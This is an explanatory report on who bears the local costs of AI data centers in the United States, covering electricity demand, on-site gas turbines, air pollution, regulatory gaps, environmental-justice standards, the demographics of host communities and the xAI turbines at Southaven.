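# Who Bears the Physical Costs of AI Development and What That Means for Legitimacy

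## How AI data centers impose costs on the places around them

Companies have run data centers, which are buildings full of computers, for decades to store files and host websites. This section covers the very large ones that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. One campus can draw as much electricity as a city, and it may also need water for cooling, new power lines and sometimes its own power plant. People all over the world use the models, but the exhaust, noise and construction mostly affect people near the site, and households on the same power grid can end up paying some of the electricity cost. In the United States, where the buildout is largest, residents, companies and regulators disagree about whether this arrangement is fair and who had the right to agree to it.

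### From a model to a neighborhood

AI computers do two kinds of work, training and inference. To train a model, thousands of specialized chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a training run to a large, steady industrial load, with the chips at or near full power for several days to several months. Inference is the everyday use of a model, such as answering a question someone types. Its power demand follows use, rising during the day and falling at night, and the operator has to own enough machines for the busiest hour.

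Most of the electricity that AI servers consume goes to using models rather than training them. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes that training took about 35% of AI servers' electricity in 2024 and will take roughly 20% in 2030.

The chips sit in racks, and by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak electricity demand of 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency's overview *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so every rack needs fans, pumps or chillers, and some cooling systems evaporate water. In buildings that serve AI, cooling and electrical losses add about 15% to the computers' own consumption, by the Berkeley estimate. Backup generators and a substation stand outside the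 computer halls. The power plant is either at the other end of high-voltage lines or right next to the building.

The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. It rose because more people use AI and because newer uses, such as video generation and software agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. Thomas points out in *Bypassing the Grid*, a study of data centers with their own power plants, that the chips in a training run have to sit close together to avoid communication delays. Most of the electricity demand from training a model can therefore fall on one town, even if the model has users on every continent.

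### Megawatts in households

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The average US household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, by the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Energy use in homes*, and there are 8,760 hours in a year, so one megawatt running all year covers

$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 8{,}760\ \text{h}}{10{,}500\ \text{kWh}} \approx 830\ \text{homes.}$$

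A gigawatt of continuous power supplies about 830,000 homes, but announcements usually give the most a site could draw. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers actually use around half of the grid capacity they request, though they add that this figure is poorly documented. At that rate, a "one-gigawatt" campus uses about as much power as 400,000 homes, which is still equivalent to a large city.

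US data centers used an estimated 192 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2024, which is 4.7% of the national total and about as much as 18 million average households use. Their projected share for 2030 is 11.8%, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. These estimates multiply chip and server shipments by the power each machine draws, and the largest uncertainty is how hard the machines for everyday use will work. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, starts from construction projects instead and projects 9% to 17%. It is somewhat reassuring that two methods with different inputs give similar results, although both extrapolate from a boom.

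AI accounts for only part of data centers' electricity use, and data centers account for only part of the growth in US demand. Energy Central, summarizing EPRI, puts AI's share of data center electricity at 15% to 25% today, and in the Berkeley central case AI servers use 55% in 2030. Data centers would cause about a third of the growth in US electricity demand from 2024 to 2030. But the national average understates their share in some states. By 2030, data centers could use more than 20% of the electricity in seven states besides Virginia, as E&E News reported in *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

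### Why developers build their own power plants

A new data center can be ready long before the grid can supply it with power. Thomas found that a connection in the busiest part of Virginia now takes up to seven years. In Texas, large customers requesting about 226 GW were waiting to connect in November 2025, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024.

Delay is expensive for an AI data center, which Thomas estimates earns $10–12 million in revenue per megawatt per year. Microsoft, for example, agreed to pay the computing company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of capacity in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. At that price, each year of delay costs the site about $3.5 billion in revenue. Fuel efficiency and the price of almost any generator that can arrive soon look minor by comparison.

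So developers put generators on the site. Engineers call such a plant "behind the meter" because its electricity never passes through the utility's meter. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI brought mobile gas generators to Memphis and powered up its first chips about four months after site work began. Other developers followed. The most efficient gas plants, which capture their waste heat to make more electricity, also have long waiting lists, so many developers buy piston engines or small turbines derived from aircraft engines. Martos (2026), of the research group Global Energy Monitor, finds that engines and simple turbines make up nearly half of the gas capacity proposed for data centers. They emit more per unit of electricity than the efficient plants do, so the developers' hurry exposes people living downwind to more pollution.

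The gas capacity planned for data centers is not a reliable forecast of how much developers will build. Martos counted 189 GW in development to power US data centers directly as of August 2026, nearly double the figure at the start of the year, but only 16.9 GW was under construction. In the Berkeley central case, all US data centers together would draw about 74 GW on average in 2030 (649 terawatt-hours over the year), and most developers would rather connect them to the grid. On-site plants do need spare capacity, 30% to 70% above demand by the IEA's analysis, but that is far too little to explain the difference. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas to be serving data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Thomas, who counts more narrowly and finds about 90 GW of plans, estimates that about 2 GW was running in mid-2026.

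Even the IEA's low figure would be more than seven times what runs today. For a host community, meaning the people who live close enough to a data center or its power plant to feel the effects, the national total matters less than whether the plant nearby goes ahead.

### How the costs leave the site

The costs reach other people by several routes, and they travel very different distances.

- Exhaust goes far. Around the gas turbines that power a data center in Southaven, Mississippi, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, found that the rise in nitrogen dioxide halved within about 4 km, but they estimate that half of the resulting deaths occur more than about 150 km away, because harmful fine particles form slowly as the exhaust drifts.
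- Water use matters as far as the river, reservoir or aquifer that supplies the site, and to everyone else who draws on it.
- Noise fades within a short distance, but some residents live only a few hundred feet from an on-site gas plant in Virginia and compare its turbines to jet engines, as Cleanview reported in *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.
- The loss of land stops at the fence, or at the last house with a view of the building.
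- Power lines run as far as the nearest strong point of the grid, often through places that have no data center.
- Shared electricity costs can spread to every customer of a utility, or across a regional grid that covers many states, though the IEA argues that data centers need not raise prices where supply is ample and the charges are well designed.

A data center that stays off the grid still competes with utilities for gas and turbines, as Oil & Gas Watch notes in its account of a study by the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group. The group counted 74 planned gas plants for data centers and expects them to release nearly 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That estimate warrants caution because the IEA projects only about 350 million tonnes in 2035 for all the data centers in the world. Both figures can be right only if many of the plants never open or run well below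 their limits.

Economists call a cost external when it falls on people who had no part in the transaction that caused it. A developer pays for gas, turbines and land, and passes those costs on to the customers who buy computing, but it doesn't pay for a neighbor's lost sleep or a stranger's heart disease. Unless a law, court or contract changes that, neither the developer nor its customers have a financial reason to consider the damage when they decide how much to build and with what equipment.

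Governments can also be tempted to ignore harm to people outside their borders. Qiang and colleagues estimate that 82% of the deaths from the Southaven turbines occur outside Mississippi, the state that authorized them. A state that counts only the harm to its own residents will undervalue pollution controls, and may reject them even when their national benefits exceed their costs.

Higher electricity bills fit the definition less neatly. When a big new customer pushes up the price of power, households lose money and power producers gain it, which economists would call a transfer rather than a waste. The distinction matters for measuring total damage, but it matters much less to a household with a larger bill, and a transfer can still be unfair.

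### Who decides what

No single American authority approves a data center. The developer collects permissions from several, and each looks at one piece.

A city council, county commission or zoning board decides whether a data center can be built on a given site, and usually sets the rules on noise and distance from houses. Local governments can also offer financial incentives. Doña Ana County, New Mexico, approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds and a 30-year property tax abatement for a campus planned by Oracle and OpenAI, as Thomas recounts. The state then blocked the gas pipeline meant to supply the campus's power plant, so county approval does not guarantee that a project can go ahead as planned.

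State regulators issue most air permits, under standards that the Environmental Protection Agency sets through the Clean Air Act. The requirements depend on how regulators classify the source of pollution. Permits for major sources include a public hearing. According to the study that Oil & Gas Watch describes, some companies planning large gas plants have instead applied for standard permits, which are meant for much smaller sources and have weaker controls and no public comment. Turbines that regulators class as temporary fall under separate rules. State law can also speed up approval. In 2025, Ohio created a 45-day approval for behind-the-meter plants, with no public notice, hearing or duty to consult local officials.

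State utility commissions approve what electric utilities may charge each class of customer. Regional grid operators run the high-voltage network and the wholesale power market, often across many states. The largest is PJM, whose territory includes Virginia. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees six of these operators, but the main Texas operator, ERCOT, is mostly outside its jurisdiction. Texas has more planned gas capacity for data centers than any other state.

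The division of authority between the states and the federal government over large electricity customers is changing. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider rules for connecting large customers, roughly those above 20 MW, to the interstate grid. In June 2026 FERC ordered the six grid operators to justify or reform their own rules for such customers. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration*, the orders leave the states in charge of the terms of retail sales (including how to divide costs among customers), who may sell power, and siting and construction. FERC seems to take the states' authority seriously. In October 2026 it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on that authority, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects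 most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. The operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM now wants to study new customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

A data center with its own power plant needs fewer of these permissions. If it never connects to the grid, the grid operator has no connection to study and the utility commission may have little to rule on. That leaves the county and the air regulator, neither of which answers to people downwind in the next state. Even for a grid-connected campus, the zoning board does not set electricity rates, the utility commission does not measure exhaust, and nobody is responsible for adding up the total burden on a community. The benefits go to others: users, the companies and their investors, and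 sometimes a county treasury.

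## Unequal burdens and who lives near data centers

Almost any large building bothers somebody, so a data center is not unjust merely because it burdens its neighbors. People who call one unjust usually draw on environmental justice, the idea that society should distribute environmental harms fairly, give those affected a share in the decisions, and treat them as equals.

### From Warren County to three demands

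In 1978 a waste hauler illegally dumped oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along about 240 miles of North Carolina roadsides. The state dug up the soil and decided to bury it in Warren County, which was poor and mostly Black. When the trucks came in September 1982, residents and civil rights leaders lay down in the road. Police made more than 500 arrests over several weeks, and the state filled the landfill despite the protests.

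The protest prompted the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice to study who lived near hazardous waste. In 1987, *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* compared zip codes with and without commercial hazardous waste facilities. Minorities made up an average of 24% of residents in zip codes with one facility and 12% in those with none. Race was a better predictor of where the facilities were than income or home values. The sociologist Robert Bullard had already found that Houston put all five of its city-owned landfills in Black neighborhoods, though only about a quarter of its people were Black. In *Dumping in Dixie* (1990), Bullard argued that polluters across the South chose places with little money or political influence because they would meet the least resistance there.

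All of this concerns distribution, meaning who ends up next to the landfill. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that theories of justice focus too much on who gets what and too little on who decides. She gives the example of a rural Massachusetts town that organized against a hazardous waste plant. Residents objected that state law did not let them refuse it, and that objection would hold even if the plant were perfectly safe.

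In *Defining Environmental Justice* (2007), the political theorist David Schlosberg argues that activists want fair distribution, participation and recognition, and that the three affect each other. Officials tend to leave groups they look down on out of decisions, and landfills tend to end up near the groups left out. In *EJAI*, Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) apply these demands to data centers by asking who bears the burdens, who has a say and whose testimony counts. Recognition is the hardest of these to measure. It is at stake when, for example, officials accept a company consultant's noise report as evidence but file residents' own records as complaints.

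### Five standards of fair distribution

People who agree that burdens should be fair can still mean different things by fairness, and three places illustrate the differences. Loudoun County, Virginia, is one of the richest counties in the country, has an enormous cluster of data centers and earns a lot of tax revenue from them. Rural northeastern Louisiana is poor, and Gault (2026) reported in *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center* that community leaders there speak well of the $50 billion campus Meta is building. The gas turbines in Southaven are in Mississippi, but Qiang and colleagues place most of the resulting deaths in other states.

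Suppose fairness means that every community carries about the same burden. Loudoun already has far more than its share, so the next data center should go somewhere else, however rich the county is. The Louisiana community could take one campus but not a cluster, even if it wanted a cluster. In Southaven, only some of the harm occurs in the county that hosts the plant, so one would have to count harm per person rather than plants per county. Equal shares also ignore how much pollution people already live with, so a neighborhood beside a refinery would get the same extra exhaust as one beside a park.

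Many environmental justice advocates hold that nobody should add harm to communities that already bear a lot of it. This standard depends on cumulative burden, the total of existing and new harms to a community. An air permit usually deals with the pollution one project adds, but residents breathe pollution from every source. Ten projects that each raise pollution by 2% together raise it by about 20%, yet a regulator who reviews them one at a time may find each too small to matter.

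Governments have built screening tools to estimate the total. *Eliminating air pollution disparities requires more than emission reduction* describes several that combine pollution with residents' social circumstances and health. California's tool, CalEnviroScreen, gives each census tract (a statistical neighborhood of roughly 4,000 people) two scores out of ten and multiplies them:

$$\text{cumulative score} = \text{pollution burden} \times \text{population vulnerability}$$

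A tract with a pollution score of 5 and a vulnerability score of 8 scores 40 overall, while one with 7 for pollution and 5 for vulnerability scores 35. The less polluted tract ranks higher because the same pollution does more harm to people who are poor or already ill. Bayview-Hunters Point in San Francisco, a former shipyard district with mostly Black, Latino and Asian American residents, is the kind of place these tools should identify. The city has zoned nearly 38% of the neighborhood for industry, compared with about 7% of San Francisco as a whole, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data center boom risks health of already vulnerable communities*. Even a fairly clean data center there would add to the burdens residents already bear.

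By this standard, Loudoun can probably host more data centers, since wealth protects people in many ways. A poor town with clean air could also host one, but a poor town next to a chemical plant could not, even if its residents had voted for it. Overriding their vote looks paternalistic. A participant in a small study by Pačes-Wiles and colleagues thought that environmental evidence could justify concern about building in a burdened community, but added that it was hard to say no, "because development is also necessary." Applying the standard to Southaven would mean checking every burdened community downwind.

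A third view is that burdens should be in proportion to benefits. Loudoun does well as a county, though the family beside the humming building gets the same tax relief as the family ten miles away. The Louisiana campus is fair if the promised money arrives and stays. The Southaven turbines do badly, since a person with heart disease two states away gets no tax revenue or job from them. That person may benefit a little from AI, by using a chatbot for example, but so may people who don't breathe the exhaust. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, sees the same mismatch in water-stressed Santiago, Chile, where data centers serve the whole world and residents with limited influence may bear the burdens.

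Under the polluter-pays principle, the operator should pay for the damage wherever it falls, whether the host community is rich, like Loudoun, or poor enough to have settled for less. This protects poor towns, because otherwise developers can look for the community that will accept noise for the least money. In principle, the operator also owes for smoke that crosses a state line, although Mississippi has little reason to collect the money on behalf of Tennessee. But paying for damage doesn't necessarily repair it. If the money goes to a state treasury, the sick person downwind is no better off, and a rich enough company may simply pay and keep polluting.

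Finally, one can add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the option with the greatest total welfare. This approach tends to favor the Louisiana campus, since fewer people live nearby and an extra dollar helps poor people more. It counts against Loudoun, which is crowded. In Southaven, it favors any pollution control that costs less than the harm it prevents, regardless of which state the harm occurs in. But total welfare can be high even when a few people are miserable, and much depends on how the analyst measures loss. If harm is measured by what people would pay to avoid it, poor people's harm counts for less because they have less money.

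The standards conflict most over the poor town that wants a data center. That case depends on how much weight to give the town's own wishes, which no formula for distribution will settle. The standards are much closer to agreement on Southaven. If the estimates of harm are right and cheap controls were available, it is hard to find a standard by which people in other states should bear the damage with no payment and no say. Claims of unfairness are strongest when burdens fall on people who get nothing in return, whatever their race or income.

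### Race and income near data centers

The environmental justice movement originally charged that polluters choose poor and minority neighborhoods. Two national studies from 2026 came to nearly opposite conclusions about whether this is true of data centers, though they covered roughly the same number of facilities.

The Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI* (2026), by Samantha Bradshaw and Dhanaraj Thakur, covers 5,291 data centers and 81,000 census tracts. According to Gault, the odds of hosting a data center are 2.2 times as high for a majority-Black tract as for a white tract in the same state, 2.6 times as high for a majority-Hispanic tract, and 4.2 times as high for a majority-Asian tract. These gaps remain after the researchers adjust for population, household income, education, land costs and distance to major transmission lines. Because very few tracts have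 a data center, the odds ratios are close to ratios of probabilities. If 1.5% of white tracts had one, for example, about 3.2% of majority-Black tracts would.

Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, matched 5,105 existing and announced campuses to their tracts and compared them with all US tracts that have none. Their summary is that data centers do not systematically go to poorer places or places with more non-white residents. Their averages are more interesting than the summary:

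| Census tracts | Non-Hispanic white | Median income | In poverty | Rural | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center opened 2010–2023 | 50% | $95,200 | 14% | 8% | 1,534 |
| Opened 2024–2025 | 55% | $112,900 | 9% | 22% | 610 |
| Planned for 2026–2030 | 60% | $91,600 | 11% | 41% | 383 |
| No data center | 58% | $85,700 | 14% | 22–23% | about 2,080 |

The racial pattern in *Redlining in the Age of AI* also appears in Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues' data among the older facilities. Sites from 2010 to 2023 are in tracts that are 50% white, compared with 58% for the rest of the country, and this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The three-point gap for 2024 and 2025 could be due to chance. The pattern reverses for planned sites, which are in slightly whiter tracts than average.

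Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) reports that 87% of operating data centers are in urban areas, but 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. Many of the older facilities are small "co-location" buildings, which rent space to several companies and need to be near customers and network hubs. Bradshaw and Thakur also found that hyperscale facilities, the huge ones large technology companies build for AI and cloud computing, typically go to white rural communities. A count that gives a small urban building the same weight as a gigawatt campus therefore mostly describes the older kind. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues put the average capacity at 21 MW for data centers that opened from 2010 to 2023 and about 100 MW for those opening from 2024 to 2030.

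City location probably explains part of the racial gap, though how much is unclear. Bradshaw and Thakur say that their results hold even though data centers cluster around diverse metropolitan areas. But the adjustments that Gault lists do not include density, and adjusting for a tract's population does little, since the Census Bureau draws tracts to have similar populations. The high figure for majority-Asian tracts also fits badly with the idea that developers look for powerless neighbors, because Asian Americans have the highest median household income of any large racial group in the country. Technology clusters such as Silicon Valley may account for some of it. Thakur doubts that developers choose communities of color on purpose and points to older decisions, such as where utilities ran their transmission lines. (Whether unintended disparities can break the law is a separate question,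 for civil rights law.)

The evidence on income is more consistent. Tracts with data centers are richer than average in all three periods, contrary to the usual account. *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025) examines the areas within a mile of 550 data centers, just under a tenth of the national total, that the EPA tracks because they fall under federal environmental law. About 4 million people live in these areas. The share who are people of color is higher than the national median, but residents are usually not poorer.

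Some evidence linking data centers to poverty is weak when compared with what chance would produce. *How the Bipartisan Dirty Data Center Boom is Leaving Taxpayers Without Power* (Barrow, 2025) cites a "very strong correlation" between data centers and social vulnerability, with nearly half of facilities in tracts above the national median. Half of all tracts are above the median by definition, so random placement would produce about the same result. Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers* reports that nearly half of 81 data centers in Washington are in tracts that score 7 or higher on the state's map of cumulative health burdens. The state ranks tracts in tenths, so about 40% of all tracts score that high, and data centers are only slightly overrepresented in them. The score also includes poverty and race, so it isn't a fully separate measure of disadvantage.

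Data centers, then, do not fit the 1987 pattern of hazardous waste sites very well. Older ones are in more diverse and somewhat richer urban neighborhoods, while AI campuses are mostly built in whiter, less populated places. In Memphis, xAI built next to poor and historically industrial neighborhoods. That case has shaped how people talk about this subject, and Bradshaw and Thakur told Gault that stories from Memphis inspired their study, but it doesn't look typical of very large sites. An unusual case can still be bad for the people who live there, and national averages don't excuse it.

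The forecasts deserve less confidence than the rest of the evidence. If companies built every planned campus in Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues' data, US data centers would use 2,086 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than three times the Berkeley projection. Most of those plans will fail or be delayed, and the campuses that do get built might be those whose neighbors had the least power to stop them.

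### The power plants are somewhere else

A data center that draws on the grid causes most of its air pollution at power plants, which may be in another county or state, so records of who lives near data centers do not show who breathes most of that pollution. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues estimate that local air pollution from generating a new data center's electricity causes $1.2 million in damage a year for centers that opened from 2010 to 2023, and $4.9 million for those opening from 2024 to 2030. They say these estimates do not identify which communities bear the damage.

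The people who live near fossil fuel plants are a different group, with a different history. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded urban neighborhoods for lending risk. It marked the worst grade in red, and often assigned it because Black people or immigrants lived there. A 2022 study in *Nature Energy* by Lara Cushing and colleagues compared these redlined neighborhoods with those one grade better. The redlined ones were 72% more likely to get a fossil fuel power plant nearby between 1940 and 1969, and present-day emissions of nitrogen oxides from plants near them were 82% higher on average. Comparing adjacent grades helps because those neighborhoods were otherwise fairly similar, but it can't show that the maps themselves caused the difference, since prejudice and cheap land predated them.

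*High populations near fossil fuel energy infrastructure across the supply chain* reports that the share of residents living within 1.6 km (a mile) of any fossil fuel facility, from gas processing to power generation, is 1.19 times as high in predominantly Black census blocks as in predominantly white ones. The ratio is 1.18 for predominantly Asian blocks and 1.33 for predominantly Hispanic ones. When data centers cause fossil fuel plants to run longer, people living near those plants bear some of the burden, even if the data center is in a wealthy suburb.

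When a data center generates its own power on site, the people who live near it also live near the smokestack. The search for existing infrastructure can also put data centers near people who have lived with power plant pollution. NYU's *Inside the Urban Machine* (2026) describes research by Ancona and colleagues, which found that a city's infrastructure and its legacy of fossil fuel industry drive where data centers go. A retired coal plant attracts developers because it has a strong grid connection and land that nobody wants for houses. Its neighbors may have breathed coal smoke for decades.

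### Living nearby does not measure exposure

All these studies measure where people live, which doesn't establish that they are harmed. For that, a data center has to emit something, such as exhaust or noise, and air or water has to carry it to people. A data center with electric cooling and seldom-used generators may barely affect the air across the street, while one with its own gas turbines affects people who live too far away to know about it.

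Hampton and Nost found that air near the 550 data centers they studied is dirtier than the national median, and that people of color near data centers breathe worse air than white people near them. But they state that their pollution data are not specific to emissions from data centers. Most of these facilities are in cities, where cars and trucks already pollute the air. Satellite data in *Physics‐Based Spatial Oversampling of TROPOMI NO2 Observations to US Neighborhoods* show higher nitrogen dioxide for racial and ethnic minorities in more than 80% of about 900 urban areas, so one would expect a similar gap around other urban buildings, such as post offices. Hampton and Nost's findings are good evidence of an existing burden, which matters for a cumulative standard, but they don't show how much data centers add to it.

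Whether data centers seem to burden some groups more than others can depend on what distance counts as near. Pew Research Center estimates that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, and a group that large is unlikely to differ much from the country as a whole. Studies of power plants commonly use three miles. *Analysis of proposed carbon capture projects in the US power sector* uses that distance and counts a neighborhood as an environmental justice community if its share of either people of color or low-income residents is at least the state average. So many neighborhoods meet criteria like these that a facility in a city would probably be within three miles of at least one.

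Using the host tract instead of a circle can also misrepresent who lives near a data center. A rural tract can be tens of kilometers across, so most of its residents may live far from the site, while a city tract may end at the road and leave out the people who live across it. For hazardous waste sites, Paul Mohai and Robin Saha showed in 2006 that this method had hidden much of the racial disparity that appeared when they counted everyone within a fixed distance. Both national studies of data centers use host tracts, and nobody knows yet which way a similar correction would move their results.

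No single distance suits every harm. A one-mile circle suits noise but would miss most of the deaths from the Southaven turbines. Distance should matter most for noise, but measurements are missing. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026) found no peer-reviewed study that linked people's measured exposure to data center noise with their health, and concluded that the exposure maps needed to judge who bears the burden do not exist.

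### Which came first, the people or the facility

Even an accurate map of who lives near a facility today doesn't show whether the residents or the facility came first. The law professor Vicki Been raised this objection in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1994. A landfill lowers the price of nearby homes. Residents who can afford to leave do so, and people who have less money, or whom discrimination keeps out of other neighborhoods, move in. Years later, a researcher finds poor and Black families living beside the landfill, even though the officials who chose the site may have treated everyone alike. Been checked Bullard's Houston sites against older census data and found that some of the disparity existed when the city chose them, but much of it developed afterward.

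Been's larger follow-up, with Francis Gupta in 1997, gave this theory little support. Neighborhoods around 544 hazardous waste facilities did not change much after the facilities arrived. The study also gave only partial support to the opposing view, that facilities are placed in poor and minority areas. Facilities that opened between 1970 and 1990 had gone disproportionately to Hispanic areas but not to poor ones, and there was no substantial evidence that they had gone disproportionately to Black ones. In 2015, Mohai and Saha applied their distance-based method to 319 facilities and found that companies had mostly placed them where minority and poor residents already lived in larger numbers, often in neighborhoods that white residents had started leaving a decade or two earlier. Their evidence on hazardous waste is better because it counts the people who live near a facility, not just those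 in the same census tract.

The dispute matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. If companies and officials pick vulnerable places, better rules for choosing sites would help. If poorer people move near the sites because housing there is cheaper, the burden will become unfair again within a generation even if the sites were chosen fairly, and the only lasting remedies are to reduce the harm or give people with less money better places to live.

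Most AI campuses are too new for the housing market to have much changed who lives near them. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues describe every census tract as it was in 2020, so the residents they count near data centers planned for 2026 to 2030 were there first. Their finding that planned sites are in whiter and somewhat richer places than average is therefore evidence of how developers choose sites. Their result for older sites is weaker evidence of this, because a neighborhood with a data center from 2010 had ten years to change before the census.

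A case in Augusta, Georgia, doesn't fit either theory. Officials first authorized a 200-acre data center there in 2022 without a public hearing, according to ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026). Construction began in 2026. Meanwhile, people were buying homes in a new development a ten-minute walk away. Zakiya Mabery was an early buyer, and two-thirds of those who moved in after her were Black. She says, "We would've never purchased a house if we knew a data center was coming." In Been's account, people knowingly accept a nuisance in return for a cheaper home. Buyers who don't know about the nuisance get no discount, and they have to sell for less when the next buyer does know.

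Bullard's path of least resistance may also still apply as data centers move to the countryside. *After white town rejected data center developers targeted black area* (Mahoney 2026) reports that developers proposed nine data centers and two substations for Colleton County, South Carolina, after they failed to build a similar campus in a predominantly white county in Georgia. That is one project, and national figures suggest that most large campuses are in white communities. But resisting a project takes lawyers, planners and officials who have negotiated with a large company before, and Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues expect small rural places to have the fewest.

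## Air pollution from on-site turbines and backup generators

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. It compresses air and burns fuel in it, and the hot gas spins a shaft that drives a generator. Almost four-fifths of air is nitrogen, which normally reacts with very little, but in a hot enough flame some of it combines with oxygen to form nitrogen oxides (NOx). Because the nitrogen comes from the air, a turbine makes NOx even when it burns natural gas, a fairly clean fuel.

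A diesel generator makes NOx in the same way. It also makes soot, because the engine sprays liquid fuel into its cylinders and some of the droplets burn without enough oxygen. Soot is one kind of PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometers across, which are small enough to pass deep into the lungs and from there into the blood.

Turbines emit some PM2.5 directly, but more can form later. Over several hours, NOx in the exhaust turns into nitric acid, which combines with ammonia in the air (much of it from farms) to make fine nitrate particles. In sunlight, NOx also helps form ozone, which irritates the lungs and worsens asthma. Nitrogen dioxide, one of the NOx gases, matters most near the source, and researchers have linked it to asthma in children. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the evidence on PM2.5, which causes early deaths, heart disease and asthma.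 The EPA assumes that no level of PM2.5 is completely safe, so air can meet the legal standard and still shorten some people's lives.

Operators can reduce NOx by injecting water to cool the flame. They can remove much more of it with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which treats the exhaust after combustion. The equipment sprays ammonia into the hot gas and passes the mixture over a catalyst, where the main reaction is

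$$4\,\text{NO} + 4\,\text{NH}_3 + \text{O}_2 \rightarrow 4\,\text{N}_2 + 6\,\text{H}_2\text{O}.$$

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) converts about 90% of the NOx into nitrogen and water vapor, but it costs money and takes time to install. A little of the ammonia used in the process also escapes unreacted, which engineers call ammonia slip, and can form fine particles.

### The temporary power plant in Southaven

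xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. (SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and now runs it as SpaceXAI. A subsidiary, MZX Tech, owns the plant.) The first gas turbines arrived in August 2025. Their combined capacity stayed below 0.7 GW through March 2026, then reached 1.5 GW in May and about 1.8 GW in July, which makes the site one of the largest power plants in Mississippi.

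A plant that big would normally need an air permit before construction. But Mississippi exempts mobile sources, and in July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) wrote to xAI that turbines on movable chassis counted as mobile if the company planned to keep them on site for less than 12 months. xAI therefore needed no construction or operating permit for the turbines and did not have to monitor their NOx emissions continuously. This exemption is reasonable for a generator that a contractor tows to a job for a few weeks. In Southaven, it applied separately to each of dozens of turbines that together match the capacity of the largest nuclear reactor in the country. Because new turbines kept arriving, the site will have had "temporary" turbines for about 23 months by the last deadline.

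The company's case rests mainly on MDEQ's letter. SpaceXAI did not respond to requests for comment for Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, but William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, defended it: "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal." The US Justice Department took xAI's side in a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and argued that shutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. The NAACP argues that dozens of turbines working together are a single stationary power plant, which needs a permit under the federal Clean Air Act. In January 2026 the EPA said that temporary turbines may still need permits if their emissions exceed federal thresholds. A month later, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) presented drone images of the site as confirmation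 that xAI was defying EPA rules. MDEQ's letter is good evidence that the company did what the state asked, but it can't establish what federal law required.

On July 30, 2026, a state commission and MZX Tech agreed on a schedule for removing the temporary fleet. The company may not add mobile turbines, most units must stop running within 12 months of arriving, and the newest can stay until July 2027. *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (Campbell, 2026) notes that the removal will take a year to complete, though SpaceXAI described it as rapid in a press release quoted in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026).

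The company is replacing the temporary turbines with 41 permanent ones. The state's permit board upheld the permit for them after a hearing on November 9 and 10, according to Ireland (2026) in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. The permit requires SCR and continuous monitoring, and limits the 41 turbines to a total of about 364 metric tons of NOx a year. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the temporary fleet was emitting about 1,900 tons a year. The permanent plant should therefore be far cleaner than the temporary turbines, although many neighbors would prefer no plant at all. More plants may follow, since Musk has announced two more data centers for Southaven, as Harress (2026) reported in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*.

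### Why the turbine counts differ

News reports put the number of turbines at Southaven anywhere from 27 to 69, mostly because the fleet kept growing. The company said in January that it was running 27. MDEQ counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 in July.

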